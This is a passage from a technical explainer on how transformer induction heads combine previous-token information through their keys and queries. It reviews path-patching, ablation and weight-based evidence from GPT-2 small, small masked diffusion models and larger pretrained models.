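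Other recent studies intervene on the training data. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet changed the weight of selected tokens when training a small language model. Suppressing tokens that favour induction almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and giving them more weight made the heads form sooner and more strongly. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Timing can also matter. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), extra weight on induction tokens delayed or disrupted learning when it came too early and sped it up when it came later. K-composition predicts the parallel changes in the two kinds of heads, but changing the data affects both layers at once, so these experiments can't isolate the link through the keys.

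## GPT-2 small: patching the keys and the queries of induction heads

Unlike the two-layer models in the earlier patching experiments, GPT-2 small has MLP layers and could use either route to induction. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues searched separately for the heads that feed the keys and the queries of GPT-2 small's induction heads. They traced the keys to two previous-token heads but found no head with a significant effect through the queries.

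### Induction heads in a task about names

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates, using names, places and objects that are each a single token. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They measured performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", because $e^{3.56}\approx 35$.

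The model can solve the task by noticing that John has appeared twice and choosing the other name. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does most of the work:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it, "went".
2. At the last position, S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and collect what those heads wrote there.
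3. The S-Inhibition heads' output changes the queries of Name Mover heads, which then attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy the name.

An induction head would normally use its attention to "went" to predict that "went" comes next, which doesn't help choose between Mary and John. In this circuit, its output is useful because it indicates that John has appeared before, and where. The logit difference therefore measures what an induction head does only indirectly, because a change to the head's keys has to pass through the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers before it affects the answer.

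The main induction heads are 5.5 and 6.9, numbered by layer and head from zero. To check that they perform induction outside this task, the researchers ran the model on 100 random tokens repeated once. Both heads were among the five that attended most to the token after the earlier copy, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the correct next token. Two more heads, 5.8 and 5.9, also attend to "went" in the name sentences, but less strongly or less selectively.

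### Path patching, run by run

Each patch needs a second text. Wang and colleagues used the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats. Suppose the sender is head 4.11 and the receiving input is head 5.5's key at "went". The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the three-name text and save every head's output. If 4.11 is a previous-token head, it writes "Tom" at "went".
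2. Run the original text and save every head's output. Now 4.11 writes "John" at "went".
3. Run the original text again. Head 4.11 gets its output from run 1, and every other head keeps its output from run 2. The MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute. Save the key that 5.5 computes from this altered stream.
4. Run the original text once more with only that key replaced. Everything downstream of it recomputes, and the change in the logit difference measures the importance of the route.

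Run 3 keeps the outputs of the other heads fixed. Otherwise, a patch to head 2.2 could change the output of 4.11, and the effect attributed to 2.2 would include an effect that passed through 4.11. Run 3 also keeps the receiving heads' outputs fixed, so when an experiment patches the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 together, the change in 5.5 can't alter the key that the run saves for 6.9.

The researchers let the MLP layers recompute because they wanted to know how information moves between positions, and only attention heads move it. Holding the MLPs fixed could have hidden real effects. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Because the MLPs recompute, however, the experiment can't show whether head 5.5 uses head 4.11's output directly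 or after an MLP has changed it.

The three-name text works for both searches. At "went", it changes the preceding name but not "went" itself. At the second "John", it has a name that hasn't appeared earlier, so a duplicate-token head has no earlier position to point to. A patch to the queries should therefore detect a pointer. Since the current token also changes there, the patch should also detect heads that merely pass on extra copies of that token, as several first-layer heads did in Redwood Research's two-layer model.

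### The keys depend on two previous-token heads

Wang and colleagues ran the procedure with each earlier head as the sender and averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of texts. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 stood out as senders to the induction heads' keys at "went". On repeated random tokens, these are also the two heads in the model that attend most to the previous token. This second test didn't involve names or induction heads, so it is good independent evidence of what the two heads do.

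Knockouts from the same study roughly indicate how much these heads matter. The researchers replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages over three-name texts, then did the same to selected heads inside it.

| Heads knocked out of the circuit | Logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.62 |
| 2.2 | 2.28 |
| 4.11 | 1.75 |
| 2.2 and 4.11 | 1.31 |
| All four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | 0.97 |

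(The paper's main test puts the intact circuit at about 3.10, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the values themselves.)

Removing the two previous-token heads halves the circuit's logit difference, a loss of 1.31, compared with a loss of 1.65 when all four induction heads are removed. If the previous-token heads help only through the induction heads, the induction heads keep about a fifth of their contribution when the previous-token heads are removed. The duplicate-token heads were still in place, so a strong pointer route should have preserved more than that.

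This estimate is rough because a knockout removes everything a head contributes at its position in the circuit, including any help it gives to heads other than the induction heads. If 4.11 and 2.2 do help other heads, the induction heads must keep more than a fifth. The circuit also leaves out most of the model's heads, some of which might support a query route.

### The queries show no significant sender

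Because Olsson and colleagues had reported pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, Wang and colleagues ran the corresponding search on the induction heads' queries at the second "John". They report in one sentence that no head had a significant effect, without giving effect sizes or a cutoff for significance. When they select backup heads elsewhere in the paper, they ignore effects below 2% of the logit difference, but they don't say whether they applied the same cutoff here.

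The result also suggests that these induction heads rely less on extra copies of the current token than the two-layer model's heads did. One possible reason is that GPT-2 small's first MLP can build a richer representation of the current token directly from its embedding, which would not show up in path patching as an effect of any head.

### The same method finds query composition elsewhere

The method can detect query composition in this model, since it does so in the Name Mover heads. Without such a positive result, a null result would mean little. When Wang and colleagues patched routes into these heads' queries at the last position, four senders caused a clear drop in the logit difference. These were the S-Inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. The Name Movers normally give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average, but patching all four routes together shifted attention from "Mary"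 to the first "John".

The researchers didn't patch the Name Movers' keys. "Mary" comes before the second "John", and a token can't attend to later ones, so the information that "John" has been repeated can't be in the key at "Mary" and has to enter through the query.

To find out what the S-Inhibition heads write, the researchers replaced the heads' whole outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations swapped Mary and the first John, which reverses any signal about position. Others changed which name was repeated, or replaced the repeated name with an unrelated one.

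| Information about the repeated name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These logit differences fit a simple sum fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}} .$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal also seems to be relative. When the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two Johns, the logit difference was 3.57, close to the original 3.56.

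The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching these heads' outputs with altered position signals caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its positions caused less than 8% of that drop. GPT-2 small therefore computes a kind of pointer and uses it in queries. The induction heads help supply this pointer, but the search found no evidence that they also receive one.

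Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, manipulated the query signal directly. They split each S-Inhibition head's weights into 64 components, each of which writes along a single line in the residual stream. They replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a chosen point on one of these lines. Moving the point one way shifted Name Mover 9.9's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way shifted attention away from the second. This worked whichever name was repeated, so the signal specifies a place in the order of names and doesn't need to carry the name itself.

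Swapping the signals from these lines between matched sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference and changed the answer in 35% of cases. In a test on shopping lists, Merullo and colleagues used three S-Inhibition heads to direct head 9.9 to particular items. At around nine or ten items, the regions of the signal space that selected each item became small and fragmented. An induction head's pointer would need much finer resolution, because it has to pick out one token among all the earlier ones.

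A method that needs no second text gives similar results. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) split a head's attention score into contributions from 64 pairs of directions, keep the few that account for most of the score, and look for earlier heads that write along those directions. Head 8.6 stood out as a source for the queries of Name Movers 9.9 and 10.0. Without this filtering, so many earlier heads appeared to contribute that the known connections were no longer visible.

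### What the query search could have missed

The S-Inhibition result shows that path patching can detect query composition in GPT-2 small when individual senders have large effects. Pointer arithmetic could still exist in heads or texts that Wang and colleagues didn't test, or in a form that is hard to detect with their procedure.

Olsson and colleagues do not say which heads they examined or which of the several sizes of GPT-2 they used. Even if they used GPT-2 small, three heads besides 5.5 and 6.9 rank among its top five for induction attention on random tokens. One of those three could use a pointer without contradicting the result for the name sentences.

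The choice of text could matter as well. In Franco and Crovella's version of the dataset, built from the same templates, the sentences are only 14 to 20 tokens long, and the repeated token is always a name. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a result from one dataset may not hold for another, because part of a network can behave quite differently on other kinds of text. An induction head might rely on a pointer only over longer distances, or only for tokens that its keys represent poorly, but neither study tests this.

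Redundant senders are a more specific concern. The circuit contains three heads that attend from the second "John" to the first: 0.1, 3.0 and, less selectively, 0.10. If each supplied part of the same pointer, patching one at a time might have little effect. In the earlier example, a head got 4 points of attention score from each route and gave [B] 0.998 of its attention. If three duplicate-token heads supplied equal shares of the pointer, patching one would lower the score from 8 to about 6.7 but the attention only to 0.994, a change so small that an experimenter would probably dismiss it.

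However, saturation should hide key effects too. If both routes were equally strong, patching head 4.11 alone would also have changed the attention very little, but it had a clear effect. Saturation can therefore hide a query route that is weak or spread across more senders than the key route, but it doesn't explain well why patching would miss a single strong sender.

Later heads can also compensate for a patch. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three main Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads copied the name instead, and the researchers labelled eight of them Backup Name Movers. One head that normally favours the wrong name, 10.7, began to favour the right one. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout is the cause, though they didn't test this. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to work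 even when parts are missing.

Compensation is a problem for any patching experiment that measures only the final answer. Franco and Crovella found that removing certain signals into head 9.6 reduced the head's attention score but improved the model's answers, so looking only at the answers would have led to a wrong conclusion about what the signals did. A search for a pointer should therefore measure the induction head's attention score before the softmax, as well as the logit difference.

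Wang and colleagues also found direct evidence that the circuit is incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. One set contained four heads: the two previous-token heads, induction head 5.5, and head 10.7. Something outside the circuit therefore affects the full model's behavior when those heads are removed. It could be another route to induction or something unrelated, such as a different way to detect that a name has appeared twice.

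Many small query effects could also add up without any one of them being significant. Patching all the earlier heads' contributions to the query together would bound their total. The three-name text is unsuitable for this because it changes the current token, so a large combined effect might only show that the query depends on which name is at the current position.

### Later evidence about the query route

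Several forum posts have examined the parts that pointer arithmetic would need. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes the shape of the model's position embeddings. A commenter on the post suggests that this shape would let a head look back a fixed number of tokens by applying the same rotation at every position. Pointer arithmetic also needs this kind of operation.

*Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* finds three duplicate-token heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. In one of them, head 0.1, attention to earlier copies of the current token decays exponentially with distance. The post also describes an MLP neuron that responds when an earlier copy is far enough back, and suggests that such neurons could help with induction later in the model. Another post, *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally*, presents a simplified version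 of a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use to measure the distance between duplicate tokens.

These findings make a query route in GPT-2 more plausible, but the same parts could serve the S-Inhibition heads, whose position signal also appears to be relative. *Induction heads illustrated*, an explanatory post, says that induction heads based on query composition seem to form less easily because they need pointer arithmetic. That would be consistent with the null result in GPT-2 small.

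The most detailed later analysis of one of these induction heads supports key composition. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split all 72 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. In head 5.5, they found a query component active on names and a key component active on tokens that follow names. When they deleted this pair from the weights, the head's induction pattern largely disappeared.

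Deleting one component of each kind would disrupt either route, so what the components respond to is better evidence of which route the head uses. A key that served only pointer arithmetic would not need to encode that a name came just before it. Still, the pair is too general to explain the whole match, because "follows a name" is true of the token after "Mary" as well as the token after "John". Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate a component for "follows John", so the head must distinguish the two tokens through other components or finer differences within this pair.

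A better test of the query route would be the donor test described earlier, using one of the altered sentences Wang and colleagues had already created. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" is the same token at the same position as before, but the earlier copy has moved. An experimenter could insert the duplicate-token heads' combined output from this sentence into 5.5's query in the original run. If 5.5 uses a pointer, some of its attention should move from "went" to "and", the token after "Mary" in the original sentence. Extra copies of the current token wouldn't confuse the result, because both sentences have "John" at that position.

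The experiment could also disable the key route first, so that saturation couldn't hide a weak pointer. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes a way to do this in all heads at once. In one run, each token passes a value of zero to the next token, and the experimenter saves the resulting keys. A second run inserts these keys wherever an induction head would use them to find its match. The equivalent for queries would block what each token receives from its earlier copies, then insert the resulting queries. It would cover every duplicate-token head together, so it could detect a pointer that no single head supplies.

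## Masked diffusion models: induction that needs both keys and queries

In GPT-2 small, an induction head can build its query from the current token's embedding, without relying on an earlier head. A masked diffusion model has to predict the token at a masked position, so the query there must get its content from somewhere else. Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small masked diffusion models to find out where.

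A masked diffusion model is trained on texts in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced with a special mask token, and it learns to predict the missing tokens from those that remain. Every position can attend to tokens on both sides, whereas positions in an autoregressive model such as GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens. To generate text, the model starts with a row of mask tokens and fills in some of them at each step. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) point out in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that such a model can predict any part of a statement from any other part.

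### A query with no token of its own

With a mask (written ?) added, the earlier sequence becomes C A B D E A ?, and the model should fill in B, which followed the earlier A. In C A B D E D ?, it should fill in E.

If the mask's query came only from its own embedding and position, it would be the same vector in both texts. If each key also carries the token before it, as in the standard account, the keys at B and E are the same in both texts too. B's score would then be the same in both texts, as would E's, so the head couldn't favor B in one text and E in the other.

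The four-term formula shows what is missing. Let $m$ be the mask's embedding and $u$ what an earlier head wrote at each position:

$$m^\top W_{QK}\,e_j + m^\top W_{QK}\,u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\,u_j$$

Only the last two terms can depend on the text around the mask. The third compares the mask's neighbour with the candidate's own token, which directs attention to the earlier A instead of the B after it. The fourth compares the mask's neighbour with the candidate's neighbour. If $u$ comes from a previous-token head, this term is largest at B, which follows the same token as the mask does. This match uses both Q-composition and K-composition.

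The query carries a token's identity rather than a position, so this isn't pointer arithmetic. Ji-An and colleagues describe a query route that uses a duplicate-token head, but that head wouldn't help here because it attends to copies of its own token, and at the mask those would only be other masks.

Since the model can attend to tokens on both sides of the mask, the same mechanism also works in the other direction. In C A B D E ? D, a next-token head can write D at both the mask and the earlier B, so the two positions match. When both neighbours are visible, as in A ? D, both matches point to B and their scores can add.

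By this argument, a two-layer model must use Q-composition, but it need not use K-composition. A next-token head could write B at the earlier A, and the later head could then use its query to find that A and copy B from the value there. This would combine Q-composition with V-composition. With a third layer, the model could instead perform ordinary induction at the visible A and then move the answer one place to the mask. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained models use their keys in the way described above.

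### Splitting the attention score

Catruna and Radoi trained attention-only masked diffusion models with one to three layers, 16 heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream, along with autoregressive models of the same shape. They analyzed the circuit in six diffusion models, using three random seeds for the two-layer model and three for the three-layer model.

To see what drives the attention, they split each induction head's score into parts. The stream at a position is a sum of components $c^a$: the token embedding, the position embedding and the output of each head in layer 0, the first layer. The score is therefore a sum over pairs of components, with one from the query's position and one from the key's:

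$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_a\sum_b\,(c_i^a)^\top W_{QK}\,c_j^b .$$

A head in the second layer has 18 components on the query side and 18 on the key side, which gives 324 pairwise terms. Each term is measured on an actual text, in the same units as the attention score. A composition score, by contrast, summarises a pair of heads using only their weights.

Layer normalisation complicates this sum because it rescales all the components together. Catruna and Radoi therefore used variants of their models with the normalisation folded away, and they leave open whether the original models use the same mechanism. In larger models, researchers usually keep the normalisation and approximate it with a linear function, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) do in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

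Kamath and colleagues split the stream into learned features instead of head outputs. In one of their examples, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". In the heads that find "Sue", a query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, query features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with key features for the same thing. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, are weak. Listing the query features and key features separately would not have shown which pairs interact strongly.

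In the small diffusion models, the largest term in the attention score came from a single layer-0 head that supplied part of the query at the mask and part of the key at the answer's earlier position. This was the previous-token head for induction heads that work from the left neighbour, and the next-token head for those that work from the right. The term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 points to the score across all the selected heads in the six models, and every other term was below 2.4.

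These figures describe the score at the correct position, but softmax attention depends only on how scores differ between positions, so a term that was equally large everywhere would have no effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) avoids this problem in its study of GPT-2 small's head 10.7. It splits the difference between the head's scores for two names into query and key components, so anything common to both names cancels. In the diffusion models, a term that matches neighbours should be large mainly where the neighbours agree, but its size at one position doesn't establish this.

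The OV circuits support the rest of the account. In a sample of 26 tokens, attending to a token tended to raise that token's own logit at the mask. Over the full vocabulary, the copied token ranked first in one representative induction head's output for about one token in five. A head that attends to B itself needs to copy straight from the token embedding, whereas a head that attended to A and collected B from the value there would need an OV circuit that reads what the next-token head wrote.

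### Removing a neighbour head

Catruna and Radoi also tested the circuit by ablation. Their induction scores on repeated random tokens ranged from about 3.5 to 4.9 nats across the replicated models. (A nat is a natural-log unit, so adding one multiplies a probability by about 2.7.) Ablating a single neighbour head lowered the score by about 2 to 3 nats. This divides the probability by roughly 7 to 20, a large effect for one of the 16 heads in its layer.

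Since general damage could also cause such a drop, their conflict prompts, in which the mask's left and right neighbours point to different answers, are more informative. For example, a text might contain A B and C D, and later A ? D. The left neighbour points to B, which followed A earlier, and the right neighbour points to C, which preceded D. Removing one neighbour head shifted the answer towards the one supported by the other neighbour. General damage would probably weaken both answers.

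The conflict prompts also count against the alternative mechanism that relies on values. Under that mechanism, the left-hand answer needs the previous-token head at the mask and the next-token head at the earlier A, and the right-hand answer needs the same two heads with their roles swapped. Removing either head would therefore harm both answers, and the model would have no clear reason to switch between them. If the model instead matches neighbour with neighbour, each answer depends on a different head, so removing one head should make the model switch to the other answer.

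Two other results fit a mechanism based on neighbours. The diffusion models were better at induction than their autoregressive counterparts when both sides of the mask were visible, but not when only the left context was. The researchers also hid large parts of the text. When they protected the two tokens on each side of the mask, the average score in the two-layer models rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as masking reached 90%. When they hid the nearby tokens instead, it fell to about 0.5. This drop shows that the information comes from nearby, but any mechanism would fail without those tokens, because the remaining text doesn't indicate what to look for.

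None of these ablations separates the keys from the queries. Each one removes a whole head, and in this circuit the same head contributes to both. Suppose a score of 5 splits as follows:

| | Key: the candidate's own token | Key: previous-token head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query: mask embedding | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Query: previous-token head | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Removing the previous-token head from the query deletes the bottom row and leaves 0.8. Removing it from the key deletes the right-hand column and leaves 0.5. Ablating the head everywhere leaves 0.3. The three results are nearly the same, and a head that used the previous-token signal only in its keys would also lose most of its score under the full ablation. The evidence that both inputs matter at once therefore comes mainly from the weights and the argument about the mask's empty query, with some support from the ablations.

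### Patching the two inputs separately

Nobody appears to have patched the keys and the queries of an induction head separately in a masked diffusion model. Catruna and Radoi patched a different signal, the fraction of the text that is masked, which they found the first layer computes. They also found that the models become less certain when more distant tokens are hidden. Copying the masked-fraction signal from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one reproduced about 40% of the increase in uncertainty on average, with a range from 13% to 88%. Precise patches are therefore feasible in these models, though this one didn't involve the induction heads' inputs.

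The closest work in larger models is *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* by Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), which examines two diffusion models that other researchers made by retraining autoregressive models with seven billion parameters. They scored the connections between components, separately scoring those that enter a head's queries, keys and values. On the John and Mary task, one of several they used, the 30 highest-scoring connections in DiffuLLaMA include one from head 5.15 to the keys of head 6.30 and one from an MLP layer to the same head's queries. Both are also among the top 30 in LLaMA-2, the model DiffuLLaMA was retrained from. In Dream, the other diffusion model, none of the top 30 enters an attention head.

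These scores use gradients to estimate the effect of each patch without running it. Kong and colleagues also don't identify head 6.30 as an induction head. In one test, they directly ablated the connections that a diffusion model shared with its autoregressive original, and accuracy on the John and Mary task fell to 28.1%. Accuracy was 92.4% when they instead ablated an equal number of random connections that the two models didn't share. But this test removed many connections at once, regardless of which input they entered.

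Retrained models may also avoid the empty query. If such a model still predicts each token from the position before it, as an autoregressive model does, that position can hold a visible token. The query could then come from that token's embedding, and key composition would be enough again.

Studies of factual recall in diffusion models patch larger units. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restores hidden states or whole attention and MLP layers. Guo and colleagues went further in LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, and restricted which tokens the name of a fact's subject could attend to in layer 0. Letting the name attend only to the words that express the relation, such as "was born in", preserved 84% of that layer's effect on recall, while letting its tokens attend only to each other preserved 21%. So in a large diffusion model, too, the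 first layer writes nearby context into a position before later layers use it. Here, the later layers that use it are mainly MLP layers, which don't have separate keys and queries as attention heads do.

Outside diffusion models, researchers have already removed the two contributions separately. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects a concept into models such as Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-4B and examines how attention changes. If $\Delta k$ and $\Delta q$ are the changes that the injection causes in a key and in the query, the change in the score is

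$$k_{\text{new}}\cdot q_{\text{new}}-k_{\text{old}}\cdot q_{\text{old}}=\Delta k\cdot q_{\text{new}}+k_{\text{old}}\cdot\Delta q .$$

Over the full context, the key and query terms were comparable in size, but removing the key term changed the attention distribution about three to seven times as much as removing the query term, by the study's measure. One possible reason is that the query term was similar at many positions, so it had little effect on the softmax output. The size of a term in such a split doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it, which is a good reason to check the diffusion result with patches.

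The donor test from the worked example could check the query and the keys separately. In C A B D E A ?, the induction head should attend from the mask to B. An experimenter could first take the previous-token head's output at the mask from C A B D E D ? and insert it into the induction head's query alone. The query would then match a token that follows D, so attention should move to E. Next, the experimenter could keep the original query and replace the keys' previous-token signals with those from C D B A E A ?. These mark B as following D and E as following A, so attention should again move to E.

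With both patches applied, the query matches a token that follows D, and the altered keys mark B as that token, so attention should return to B. If the patches merely damaged the head, their effects would be unlikely to cancel in this way, so this result would be direct evidence that the head compares a neighbour in its query with a neighbour in its key.

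## Whether weights predict the route in deeper pretrained models

In two-layer models, researchers could link induction heads to a previous-token head by multiplying a few weight matrices. If this worked in deeper models, they could find a head's route without designing a pair of texts for each question. So far, researchers have used the weights to identify some connections in GPT-2 small well, but the link into an induction head's keys is harder to identify this way. In larger models, the weights show that previous-token heads and induction heads share a small set of directions, but not which head feeds which.

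### What changes with depth

A composition score compares what one head writes with what a later head reads, without accounting for the computation in between. Deep models do a lot of that computation. Induction head 5.5 in GPT-2 small comes after 60 heads and five MLP layers, and a head in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B comes after 480 heads and 15 MLP layers.

These layers respond to what earlier heads have written. Suppose an earlier head writes $w$, and a layer in between responds by adding $Jw$. The later head then reads

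$$w+Jw .$$

If $w$ is perpendicular to the direction $k$ that the later head's keys read, the rank-one K score is 0. But if $Jw=k$, and $w$ and $k$ have length 1, the vector that arrives is $w+Jw$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with $k$. If instead $w=k$ and $Jw=-w$, the score is 1 but nothing arrives.

Layer normalisation adds a second difficulty, because it divides the stream by its overall size before each read. Suppose a previous-token head adds a vector of length 2. That is a fifth of the stream's length if the stream has length 10, but a twentieth if later layers increase it to 40. All senders at that position shrink by the same factor, so their ranking there stays the same, but the strength of the match relative to other positions changes, and the weights alone don't determine it.

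Rotary position embedding makes a head's QK matrix depend on the distance $\Delta$ between two tokens. It splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair at its own speed. If a query and key point in the same direction before rotation in a pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token, that pair contributes to the attention score in proportion to $\cos(0.01\,\Delta)$, which is 0.995 at a distance of 10 tokens, 0.54 at 100 and −0.42 at 200. Merullo and colleagues say this dependence on distance is why they can't calculate query and key scores for rotary models in the usual way.

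They suggest using the query or key matrix alone, though they didn't try it. For keys, the numerator would be $\lVert W_KW_{OV}\rVert_F$, which is the same at every distance because rotating a matrix's output doesn't change its norm. But this version ignores which key directions the queries use.

### Splitting the matrices in GPT-2 small

A score based on whole matrices can also hide a signal that uses only a few directions. Suppose an earlier head writes 64 directions and a later head reads 64, all with equal strength, and the two share exactly one. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the composition score would be about 0.039, compared with 0.036 for unrelated heads. Scoring the shared direction separately against everything the later head reads gives 0.125, more than three times the chance level.

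Merullo and colleagues tested the plain score on connections that Wang and colleagues had already found by patching. They chose one example of each kind of composition:

- previous-token head 4.11 to the keys of induction head 5.5
- duplicate-token head 3.0 to the values of S-Inhibition head 7.9
- the S-Inhibition heads to the queries of Name Mover 9.9

The connected heads did not reliably score higher than random ones. The researchers then used singular value decomposition to split an OV matrix into 64 components and scored each one separately.

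This made the query and value connections much clearer. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for composition with 9.9, and the other S-Inhibition heads also had a single dominant component. In head 3.0, two components stood out for their composition with the values of 7.9.

Head 4.11 had no such outlier for the keys of 5.5, perhaps because it has to pass on more information than an S-Inhibition head does. An S-Inhibition head can steer a Name Mover by indicating the first or the second name, which takes only one direction. A previous-token head has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens, so it probably uses many directions at once. Interference from other layers probably isn't the main reason, since only one MLP layer lies between 4.11 and 5.5.

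Merullo and colleagues tested whether the high-scoring components matter by deleting them from the weights and measuring how much more head 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Deleting the top-scoring component of one S-Inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, though deleting head 7.3's component had little effect.

In another test, keeping only the highest-scoring component in each S-Inhibition head reduced the difference from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The largest singular values dominate the plain composition score, but here they carry almost none of the relevant signal.

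Even a very high component score doesn't show that a connection matters for a particular task. Among heads before layer 9, head 8.3 had the component that scored highest with head 9.9's queries, but deleting this component changed the attention difference on the name sentences by less than 0.01. On web text, pushing the stream along the component's direction raised 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 had attended to, but inconsistently and only from 9% to 12% on average. The weights reveal connections that a model could use on some text, and patching tests which of them it uses on the texts in the experiment.

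Cao and colleagues bring text into the score itself. If component 1 writes along $u_1$ and component 2 reads along $v_2$, their interaction score is

$$\mathbb E\,[g_2\,e_1]\;(u_1\cdot v_2).$$

Here $e_1$ is how strongly component 1 writes at a token, and $g_2$ is 1 if component 2 is active there and 0 otherwise. Two components that align perfectly but are never active together score zero. The strongest inputs to the values of S-Inhibition head 8.6 included a component of duplicate-token head 3.0 and one of induction head 5.5, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' circuit. But the link from 5.5 to 8.6 involves the induction head's output, so it doesn't show which earlier head supplies the induction head's keys.

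### Shared directions in ten pretrained models

In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) studied how models copy sequences unlike any in their training data. They looked for the link between previous-token heads and induction heads in ten pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 9B.

Their first measure, the diagonal score, looks for a match between equal tokens. It tests how close $M=W_{QK}W_{OV}$, the product of the induction head's QK matrix and the previous-token head's OV matrix, is to a positive multiple of the identity matrix. The score is the mean of the diagonal entries of $M$ minus the mean of all its entries, divided by the standard deviation of all its entries. When the overall mean is near zero, this is approximately

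$$z\approx\frac{\operatorname{tr}M}{\lVert M\rVert_F},$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}M$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Olsson and colleagues had used a similar measure, the trace of the matching term, scaled by how closely the earlier head's attention resembled that of an ideal previous-token head.

The diagonal score is better suited to induction than the composition score. Directions that match equal tokens all add to the trace, whereas accidental overlaps are as often negative as positive, so they tend to cancel. If two heads in GPT-2 small match perfectly along 64 equally strong directions, their diagonal score is about 8, while randomly oriented heads typically score within 0.1 of zero. The composition score for the same pair is only about 3.5 times its chance level. The diagonal score is also negative for a head that avoids matching tokens.

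The second measure, the subspace matching score, takes the ten strongest directions that the previous-token head writes and the ten strongest that the induction head's keys read. Each set spans a ten-dimensional subspace, and the score is the cosine of the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The score is therefore 1 if the subspaces share even one direction. In 768 dimensions, two random subspaces of this size would score roughly 0.2.

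Song and colleagues first tried both measures on a two-layer model with one head per layer. The scores rose abruptly after about 2,000 training steps, just as the model learned to copy new sequences. When the training data contained only 100 different repeated patterns, the model memorised them instead and the scores were quite different. This suggests the measures track the copying mechanism rather than training in general.

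Most of the ten pretrained models use rotary embeddings. The researchers removed the rotation by treating the query and key as if they were at the same position. In the small model, results were similar at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens. This supports the simplification at short distances, but that model's sequences were only 64 tokens long, so the test provides little evidence about matches hundreds of tokens back.

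In each pretrained model, they ranked the heads by their attention on a block of 25 random tokens followed by a copy of the block. The ten strongest previous-token heads and the ten strongest induction heads aligned much better with each other than random pairs of heads did. They then changed the weights to test whether this alignment mattered for copying.

In one experiment, shuffling the QK matrices among the selected induction heads only slightly lowered the probability of the correct tokens, whereas replacing them with matrices from other heads lowered it a great deal. Shuffling and replacing the OV matrices of the previous-token heads had the same effects. The heads in each group therefore seem to use roughly the same encoding, which would let most previous-token heads provide usable input to most induction heads.

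In the other, they combined the QK matrices of the selected induction heads and extracted the directions that their keys read most strongly. They call the space spanned by these directions the bridge subspace. It had 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small and about 5% of the dimensions in the larger models, for example 200 of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this space, the two edits are

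$$W_{QK}\leftarrow W_{QK}VV^\top \quad\text{(keep)},\qquad W_{QK}\leftarrow W_{QK}(I-VV^\top)\quad\text{(remove)}.$$

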